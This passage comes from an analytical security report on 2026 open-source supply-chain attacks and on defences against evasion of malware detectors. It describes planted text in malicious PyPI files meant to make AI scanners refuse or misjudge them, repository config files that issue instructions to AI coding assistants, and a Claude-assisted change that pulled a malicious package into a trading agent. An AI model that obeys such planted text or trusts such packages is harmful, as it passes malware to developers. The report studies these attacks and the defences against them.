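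SecurityWeek reports that researchers had linked at least 57 npm packages to Miasma by 5 June. That day, the attack also spread outside the registries when an intruder used a stolen contributor account to add four configuration files to a Microsoft project on GitHub. Opening the project in one of four common coding tools could run the malware or give instructions to an AI assistant. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. Zscaler points out that package scanners don't examine these files, so the attacker didn't have to deceive them.

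Some copies survived without any disguise. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes five GitHub repositories that were still distributing malware of this kind, with contents that exactly matched known samples. Exact matches are the easiest malware to recognise, so their survival suggests that either nobody had scanned those repositories or nobody had acted on the results.

### The Hades wave and text for AI scanners

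On 7 June 2026 Socket reported 37 malicious files across 19 PyPI packages, many of them used in biology. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* later added 23 files, bringing the total to 60 files in 37 packages. The first group came from a compromised maintainer account. Some of the later packages were also real projects, while others had names that imitated popular software. For ensmallen, a machine-learning library, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-232* (2026) confirms that the attacker published with stolen credentials.

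The main malicious file opened with the text for AI scanners discussed in the previous section. Cloudsmith suggests that the text, besides aiming for a refusal or a false verdict, might have been meant to make a model mistake the file for a prompt injection experiment and overlook the worm. The text could only work after the attacker had gained the ability to publish.

It is also unclear whether the text delayed anyone. StepSecurity and Zscaler explain how it could produce a wrong verdict, but neither reports a scanner that gave one. Endor Labs quickly quarantined at least one package that contained the text. Socket reports that its AI scanner identified the startup code in another package, langchain-core-mcp, but that package did not include the file containing the text, so the result does not show whether the text would have affected the scanner.

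The attackers also used methods aimed at conventional scanners. The first packages ran their malware through a file that Python reads whenever it starts. Several later ones put the code that starts the malware in a compiled component, where a scanner that reads only Python source would not see it. The langchain-core-mcp package contained this starting code but not the malware itself, and the code searched the computer for it. Socket thinks this might evade a rule that expects both parts in one package, but that the attacker may instead have left a file out by mistake.

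StepSecurity found another way that attackers gained time, without involving a detector. A background program checked whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and deleted the victim's files if it didn't. This threat discourages victims from cancelling their tokens promptly, though the program stopped after 72 hours. The attackers evidently wanted to keep their access after discovery as well as to delay discovery.

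StepSecurity also describes code for copying the worm to other computers and publishing infected packages with new provenance, but Zscaler lists no worm propagation for this wave. Both accounts could be right if the malware was able to spread but nobody observed it doing so.

The published counts overlap and measure different things, so they cannot be added together:

| Attack in 2026 | Packages | Malicious versions or files | Source |
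|---|---:|---:|---|
| litellm and telnyx, March | 2 | 4 | Datadog |
| TanStack, May | 42 | 84 | Linsley |
| Red Hat, June | 32 | 96 | Zscaler |
| Miasma on npm, to 5 June | at least 57 | over 300 | SecurityWeek |
| Hades on PyPI, June | 37 | 60 | Socket |
| Whole campaign as Socket tracked it in June | 143 | 471 | Socket |

StepSecurity's list for Hades has 29 packages and omits several on Socket's list whose names suggest tools for AI agents. Socket, StepSecurity, Datadog and Zscaler all sell security products, so they have a reason to stress how advanced the attacks were, though Red Hat confirms the figure of 32 packages.

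### North Korean campaigns against maintainers and coding agents

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, which MeriTalk dates to 29 July 2026, links four npm compromises to one group with medium confidence. In three, the attackers deceived a trusted maintainer and then published a malicious update. They took over debug and chalk in September 2025, and in March 2026 they took over axios, which has more than 100 million weekly downloads. AWS cites the security company Wiz's estimate that the debug and chalk attack affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

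The fourth package, typo-crypto, contained a malicious file, added in March 2025, that did nothing unless the program received a particular input. AWS found it about a year later while investigating the axios attack, and considers it a small-scale trial. A sandbox that never supplied the right input would have recorded harmless behaviour. But the package also had few downloads, so its late discovery could equally be due to lack of attention.

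AWS describes several other designs that separate a package from its harmful behaviour. Some packages fetch instructions from a server that the attacker can change later, so an installed copy can turn malicious without a new release to scan. Others contain encrypted code but not the key, or look for signs of a real developer's computer before acting. Attackers also split one operation among several packages, each of which looks harmless alone. A scanner may therefore analyse its input correctly and still miss the attack. AWS, which sells a scanning service, gives no figures for how common these designs are or how often they get past scanners.

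The report is weaker evidence about attacks on AI reviewers. It states that "threat actors are beginning to probe AI-based code systems", but this refers to attackers in general, and the report describes no case of the North Korean group doing so. It also predicts that prompt injection in malicious packages will become more common.

A second campaign, PromptMink, may have taken advantage of AI in a different way. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign, which ReversingLabs attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. Over seven months the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly aimed at developers of cryptocurrency software. The first layer of packages did something useful and contained no malware, but depended on a second layer that stole passwords and keys.

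This arrangement let the attackers recover easily when a malicious package was removed. ReversingLabs began detecting one such package on 25 September 2025, and npm removed it on 7 October. The same day, the attackers published the same code under a new name and pointed their harmless package at it. The harmless package kept its reputation, and the attackers had to replace only the package that scanners had caught. ReversingLabs has also detected the replacement since October, but the attackers were still releasing new versions of it on npm in late March 2026.

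According to Pezo, the attackers changed their methods because scanners kept finding the disguised JavaScript. In February they moved the malware into a complete executable, which increased its size from 5.1 KB to about 85 MB. Pezo considers evasion the only reason for this move, since anyone using an npm package can already run JavaScript. Large executables are unusual in npm packages, and in March the attackers switched to smaller compiled components. This is some of the best evidence that attackers on npm respond to detection, though it does not show which change fooled which scanner.

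Pezo believes that the attackers wanted AI coding agents to choose their packages. The evidence is the large number of packages, documentation that praised them at length, and two known uses. In January 2026 a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, mentioned using one of the harmless-looking packages. In February a change that Claude Opus had helped write added the same package, and the malware with it, to a cryptocurrency trading agent.

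Two examples cannot show that agents are easier to deceive than people, or that the attackers designed the packages for agents. A coding agent that picks a library counts as a detector here only if somebody has asked it to check the library for malware. In PromptMink, AI systems gave an attacker access through misplaced trust, so the attack is closer to deceiving a maintainer than to evading a scanner.

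### Whether evasion causes compromise or prolongs it

No public account of these attacks proves that any of the attackers began by evading an AI model. They got in with stolen credentials, through misconfigured automation, by winning people's trust, or by publishing packages that looked useful.

This finding is weakest for the step before the theft. Phishing emails that reached maintainers had passed whatever filters their mailboxes used, and many mail services use machine-learned filters. The malicious add-on at Red Hat and the trading program at 3CX may also have passed a detector on the employee's computer. Investigators have not published what these detectors did. An email can also get through because it resembles ordinary mail, without its author altering it to change a model's decision.

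One reading of the record is that attackers get in through stolen trust, and evasion only delays discovery. Three cases support this. The TanStack attacker published everything in six minutes and did not need to hide from a scanner during that time. Much of the exposure from litellm came after the first report, and some PromptMink packages stayed on npm after a scanner had recognised them. In all three cases, faster action by the people who ran the project or the registry would have changed more than better disguise.

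The other reading is that delay determines how much damage an attack does. For a single popular package, the number of downloads grows in proportion to time:

downloads = r × T,

where r is the rate and T is the time before removal. At litellm's average of about 780 downloads a minute, a disguise that delayed removal by ten minutes would have added about 7,800. A worm can grow much faster, because each victim may infect others. If the number of victims doubles every D hours, it reaches

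victims = V × 2^(T / D),

where V is the number at the start. Suppose that D is four hours, an invented figure. A disguise that hides the worm for another eight hours then quadruples the number of victims, and one that hides it for another day multiplies the number by 64.

This argument is sound if the worm keeps spreading during the delay. In Zscaler's comparison, however, only the two waves of 2025 republished themselves through each victim's packages. In the later waves, attackers mostly published many packages at once. None of the reports measures a doubling time, and growth would slow anyway as the worm ran out of victims with publishing rights.

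The two readings are compatible, since one concerns how an attack starts and the other how large it gets. The first describes the 2026 waves better, because they did much of their damage within minutes or hours, and people's response times account for a large part of that damage. Evasion is more clearly useful in slow campaigns such as SolarWinds, whose attackers wanted to stay inside a few networks, and PromptMink, whose attackers kept updating the same malware for months.

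There is little evidence that evading an AI model either started or prolonged an attack. Hades is the only one of these attacks known to include text targeting AI scanners, and the only published response time for packages in that wave was short. Whether the text worked elsewhere is unknown, because a company whose scanner failed might not have announced it.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | Detector in the way | Was it evaded? | Did that change the outcome? |
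|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build system, then signed updates | Customers' security tools | Yes, but no AI model identified | Probably gave months of extra access |
| 3CX, 2023 | Tampered program on an employee's computer, then signed updates | Customers' security products | Reportedly not | Users reportedly dismissed the alarms |
| xz, 2024 | Trust earned as a contributor | Google's automated testing, not an AI detector | Yes, by having a check turned off | Little, as an engineer found the malware within weeks |
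| typo-crypto, 2025 | Not established | None identified | Unknown; the malware stayed inactive without a set input | Unclear, and few people downloaded it |
| debug and chalk, 2025; axios, 2026 | Deceived maintainers | None identified | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025 | Phishing of maintainers | Install-time scanning in November | Yes, according to Zscaler, which names no scanner | Unknown |
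| PromptMink, 2025–2026 | Useful-looking packages with malicious dependencies | Package scanners | Attempted repeatedly; ReversingLabs still detected the malware | May have prolonged the campaign, as did new package names |
| Trivy, litellm and telnyx, March 2026 | Misconfiguration and leftover credentials, then a stolen token | None identified | Unknown | Unknown; about half the exposure followed the first report |
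| TanStack, May 2026 | Misconfigured automation | Provenance checks and outside researchers | Provenance was valid; a researcher found the malware within 20 minutes | No evidence that evasion did |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Malicious code-editor add-on | None identified | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft project, June 2026 | Stolen contributor account | None; package scanners do not read the files used | Not needed | Not applicable |
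| Hades, June 2026 | Stolen credentials and imitation packages | AI and conventional scanners | Attempted; no failed AI scanner identified | No evidence that it did |

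## Defences and what tests of them have shown, 2018 to 2026

Most of the supply chain attacks described above succeeded without evading any known AI detector, so better detectors would address only part of the problem. Some defenders try to make models harder to evade, while others limit the harm a malicious release can do even if nobody recognises it.

### Why many defences failed when retested

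Researchers often test their proposed defences with existing attacks. Good results may mean that a defence prevents evasion, or only that it disrupts those particular attacks. To find out which, a tester needs an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences for image classifiers with adaptive attacks. A leading machine-learning conference had just accepted papers on all nine, and their designers claimed that they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which stop attackers from using a model's gradient to find its vulnerabilities but leave the model vulnerable. The adaptive attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

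The attackers used a different method for each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences first cleaned the image with a program that had no usable gradient. Because cleaning barely changed the image, the attackers ran the program as usual but calculated the gradient as if it had changed nothing. Other defences altered each image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. A third type of defence used such long chains of calculation that the gradient became too small or too large to use, so the attackers restated the problem in variables that avoided the chain.

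Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows more. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that their absence is not proof, because the signs do not cover every case.

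Attacks also got past later defences. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 study that defeated thirteen more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks also bypassed language model defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests written to make a model break its rules).

An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does. An attack's success rate in a test is therefore a minimum that a better attack may raise.

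### Adversarial training

The two defences in the 2018 study that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The better known of them still classified 47% of altered images correctly, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. The method chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average, over the training data, of

max L(θ, x′, y), taken over all x′ in Δ(x),

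where L is the model's error, y is the correct label and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker is assumed to be able to make. This gives no guarantee, because training may not find the worst version in Δ(x) and a real attacker may not be limited to that set.

Montaruli and colleagues tested their adversarially trained package detectors with an attack that made the same kinds of change as the training examples. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that learns new kinds. The attack uses reinforcement learning to decide which pieces of code from harmless Android apps to insert into a malicious app, and when to try the result on the detector.

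They trained seven kinds of detector against this attack, which then evaded them 9.9% of the time on average. An older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which was not used in that training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Training against the older attack was less effective. That attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and the new one 62.4%. The older attack always takes the step that looks best at the moment, so its examples are less varied.

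The defence lowered the detectors' average F1 from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month of testing. More seriously, when McFadden and colleagues used only half of the code pieces in training, an attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found a similar limit with Windows malware. They used one attack that altered a program's features directly and another that rewrote the program itself while preserving its behaviour. Training a detector against either attack did not protect it from the other. Training on altered versions of recent malware cut the success rate of the program-rewriting attack from 13% to 5.1% with little loss of recall. Including older malware cut it to 3.2%, but malware detection fell by 32–44%.

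Gmail's file-type model showed the same trade-off. When Nasr and colleagues trained a version to withstand changes to ten bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%. When trained to withstand 15 changed bytes, its accuracy fell below 90%. Altered files still evaded detection as the number of changed bytes grew.

Ordinary retraining can also undo the protection. When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors each month with new apps, the attack's average success over three years was 19.4%, compared with 0.1% without updates. Adding altered malware to the updates kept the average at 0.6%. However, they had fixed the attacker's strategy before the updates began, so the test was not adaptive.

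### Scores that added content cannot lower

Spammers added innocent words to their messages, and the researchers who evaded Cylance added strings from a game. Both methods work on detectors that let harmless content offset malicious content. In a score-monotone detector, adding a feature may raise the score or leave it unchanged but can never lower it:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

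The simplest way to build one is to ignore evidence that a program is harmless. In this invented example, both detectors block programs that score above 2.0:

| Program | Suspicious content | Harmless content | Ordinary detector | Score-monotone detector |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Malware | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0, blocked | 3.0, blocked |
| The same malware with harmless code added | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5, passed | 3.0, blocked |
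| Legitimate backup tool | 2.4 | −1.5 | 0.9, passed | 2.4, blocked |

The score-monotone detector stops the altered malware but also blocks the backup tool, which legitimately reads private files and sends them elsewhere. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would let through both the tool and any malware that scores 2.4.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) proved in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a score-monotone detector is robust if the attacker's changes can only increase its features. Many common features do not meet this condition. For example, an attacker who adds data to a file cannot reduce its number of sections but can reduce the share of its bytes that have a particular value. On the EMBER features, which include such shares, a score-monotone neural network withstood eight attacks for 71.5% of the malware tested, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

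Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that are hard to reduce. A score-monotone network using these features resisted all eight attacks, but it ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one only 69.0% of the time. An ordinary network using the same features did so 89.9% of the time and also resisted all eight attacks, though its resistance was not guaranteed.

Some features that attackers can manipulate become robust when combined. For example, if an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It ranked files correctly 93.0% of the time using the EMBER features and withstood the attacks for 96.0% of the malware. Its protection depends on which attacks it learned from.

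Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this drawback for Android malware detection. Their detector converts each feature of an app, such as a permission, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps the largest value among the app's features instead of adding the values up. An extra feature can raise these maximums but cannot lower them. Because the final score gives none of them a negative weight, an extra feature cannot lower the score either.

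In tests on 30 months of apps from Google Play, none of five attacks, including a white-box attack adapted to the detector's design, evaded it. Its F1 was 38.4%. A version that allowed negative weights in the final score had an F1 of 48.1%, but the white-box attack evaded it 96.5% of the time. An earlier score-monotone detector, based on decision trees, had an F1 of 23.9%. When the attacker altered all the malware, including the samples used for monthly retraining, the new detector had the highest F1 of any tested, because the attacks did not affect it.

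The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues did not test attacks that remove or disguise features, which are common in malicious packages. For example, encoding a web address removes the readable address from the features as well as adding encoded text.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness guarantees that a detector gives the same answer for an input x and every x′ within a stated distance r of x. The guarantee covers any kind of change up to that size, but not larger ones.

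Huang and colleagues count distance as the number of bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Their method makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each at random, and lets a neural network classify what remains. The majority decides. Suppose that the method deletes each byte with probability p, and that the attacker replaces r bytes. With probability p^r, all of the replaced bytes disappear from a copy, and the network receives the same input as it would have without the attack. If a share μ of the copies of the original file were classed as malicious, the share after the attack is at least

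μ − 1 + p^r.

The verdict cannot change while its minimum share of the votes is above one half. With p = 0.995 and r = 100, p^r is about 0.61, so a verdict that had 95% of the votes would keep at least 56%. Huang and colleagues proved that the same limit holds for insertions and deletions.

The method was applied to MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. On one dataset, with p = 0.995, accuracy on unaltered files fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median guarantee covered changes of up to 137 bytes. For 91% of files, the detector was correct and the guarantee covered at least 128 bytes. On files from VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% with a median guarantee of 68 bytes. Computing each guarantee takes on the order of 1,000 runs of the network.

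These guarantees are much too small for the attacks described earlier. A change of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a typical file, while the shortened Cylance attack added 60 KB. In tests, four of six published attacks, most of which exceeded the certified size, succeeded less often against this method than against ordinary MalConv, but that result is not a guarantee. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) warns that larger permitted changes, which a larger guarantee would require, can make malicious files more similar to benign ones and affect the false positive rate.

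*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that measures distance in the EMBER features instead of bytes. It removes groups of features at random, adds noise to some of the others and takes a majority vote. With noise in 10% of the feature groups of altered malware, recall was 99.86%, compared with 94.77% for an ordinary detector.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Random noise is not an adaptive attack. Without the noise, the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the malware, so the tool used to alter it had little effect. The formula for the guarantee was also developed for noise added to every feature, but Giri and colleagues add noise to only some, so the original proof does not directly cover their method.

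### Hardening a language-model scanner

Companies that use another firm's language model often cannot retrain it, but they can control what it receives and how their scanner uses its answers. Five measures address the weaknesses described earlier:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Screen or remove comments before the model reads the code | Measured, with fewer than 3% of attacks succeeding |
| Isolate the file as data | Measured, but less effective than screening comments |
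| Count a refusal or malformed answer as no verdict | Recommended |
| Treat manipulative text as evidence of malice | Recommended, with one successful example from Koi |
| Check the file's claims against verified facts | Recommended, with only related measures tested |

Choi and colleagues tested scanners that look for security flaws in code, not for malware. Telling the scanners to distrust comments gave little protection and could backfire. Screening comments first and removing claims that could not be verified worked better than isolating the comments inside the scanner. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers tested screening only against the strongest version of each type of attack.

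Removing comments leaves text hidden elsewhere in place. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also examines text strings, variable and function names, and decoy code, and removes or neutralises suspicious passages. Its F1 score for finding such passages averaged 80% over six kinds of attack. This score does not measure how often a reviewer then reached the right verdict. Removing a string may also remove evidence, such as the address to which malware sends stolen passwords.

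A scanner should keep a record of what it removes, so that manipulative text can still count as a warning sign. The false positive rate of treating such text as a warning sign is unknown. Escalating refusals, as Zscaler recommends, gives people more cases to review.

The most direct defence against a false explanation is to check its claims. If a package is presented as coming from a company, the scanner can check which account published it. Under the stricter instructions that halved Gemini's false benign verdicts, the model was asked to verify such claims but was given no outside facts to check them against.

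### Sandboxes, signatures and publishing rights

Some controls work even if no detector recognises the malware. A sandbox, for example, can limit what a program can reach as well as record what it does. If a build system runs install scripts without access to passwords or the network, a malicious script can't read the passwords or send them to an attacker.

Blocking install scripts altogether is simpler. Semgrep's *Your Window of Exposure is the Attacker's Window of Opportunity* estimates that this would have prevented most of the major attacks of 2025, including both waves of Shai-Hulud. Semgrep sells code scanning, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of a free setting. The setting does not stop malicious code that runs when a developer uses the package.

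A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Provenance adds a signed record of where and how a package was built and which account built it. An installer that requires provenance from the project's usual build system will reject a release that an attacker with only a stolen password uploads from another computer. But provenance does not stop malicious code that enters before or during the build, as the TanStack and Red Hat releases showed.

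Projects can also limit publishing rights, for example by issuing tokens that work for only one package or for a few minutes. A worm that finds such a token can infect fewer packages. The protection is incomplete, since the TanStack attacker stole a short-lived credential while it was still valid. Registries can restrict changes to old releases. According to the security company Aviatrix, in July 2026 PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. This prevents an intruder from adding a file to a version that users have trusted for months.

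### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore versions published within the last few days. This gives registries and researchers time to find malware before most users install it.

*Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a count by William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025. In eight of the ten supply chain attacks he examined, the attacker had less than a week to reach victims, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of them. The sample is small and leaves out undiscovered attacks, which a waiting period is least likely to stop.

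In 2026, PyPI quarantined litellm and telnyx within hours. Schneider concludes in *Dependency cooldowns* that waiting before installing new versions would probably have protected users from the malicious releases of litellm and axios. He treats Trivy differently because its attackers redirected existing version labels to malicious code, which a rule based on version age might not have blocked. A one-week wait would have been too short for PromptMink, some of whose packages stayed on npm for months. Amazon's altered coding assistant is a borderline case because Amazon had withdrawn it by the eighth day after its release.

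Waiting periods became widely available within a year. Willison (2026) notes that pnpm and Yarn, two alternative installers for npm packages, added them in September 2025. npm's own installer followed in February 2026. According to Willison, Python's pip added a setting in January 2026 that accepted only fixed dates, and in April it added one that accepted a number of days. Aviatrix reports that Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, began waiting three days by default in July.

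The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes also arrive later. Users can exempt packages they trust, but attackers often take over such packages. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* adds that waiting does not protect against accidental flaws in releases that are already old enough to install.

A waiting period also makes evasion more valuable to attackers. With a seven-day wait, malware has to remain undetected for that long to reach anyone who waits. Attackers might respond with better disguises or code that stays inactive for longer. If everyone waited, malware that researchers usually discover through its effects on victims might also take longer to find.

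### When a second check helps

Defenders often put several checks in series and block a package if any of them raises an alarm. The share of malware that gets past two checks is

m₁ × m₂|₁,

where m₁ is the share that the first check misses and m₂|₁ is the share of those missed packages that the second check also misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 malicious packages reach two checks, each of which misses 20% of them:

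| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Packages the first check misses | 200 | 200 |
| Packages the second check misses | 200 | 200 |
| Packages both checks miss | 40 | 120 |

If the errors are independent, the second check misses 20% of the 200 packages that got past the first, or 40, and stops the other 160. In the right-hand column, the same features mislead both checks, so the second misses 60% of the 200, or 120, and stops only 80, although it is equally accurate in both cases. The second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of benign packages and these errors are independent, the pair flags 1.99%.

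McFadden and colleagues' results suggest that detectors often share errors. They tested malicious apps that all the detectors caught before any changes. Versions altered to evade one detector also evaded another 43.3% of the time on average. The rate was still about 41% when the two detectors differed in design, features and the period of their training data.

A second check helps most when it relies on evidence that the attacker's change does not affect. For example, code inserted to lower a package's malware score does not give the package valid provenance. But an attacker who knows about both checks can try to defeat them together, as the TanStack attacker might have done by adding disguised code to a release that already had valid provenance. A realistic test has to attack all the checks at once, because multiplying their separately measured miss rates gives the combined rate only if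 their errors are independent.
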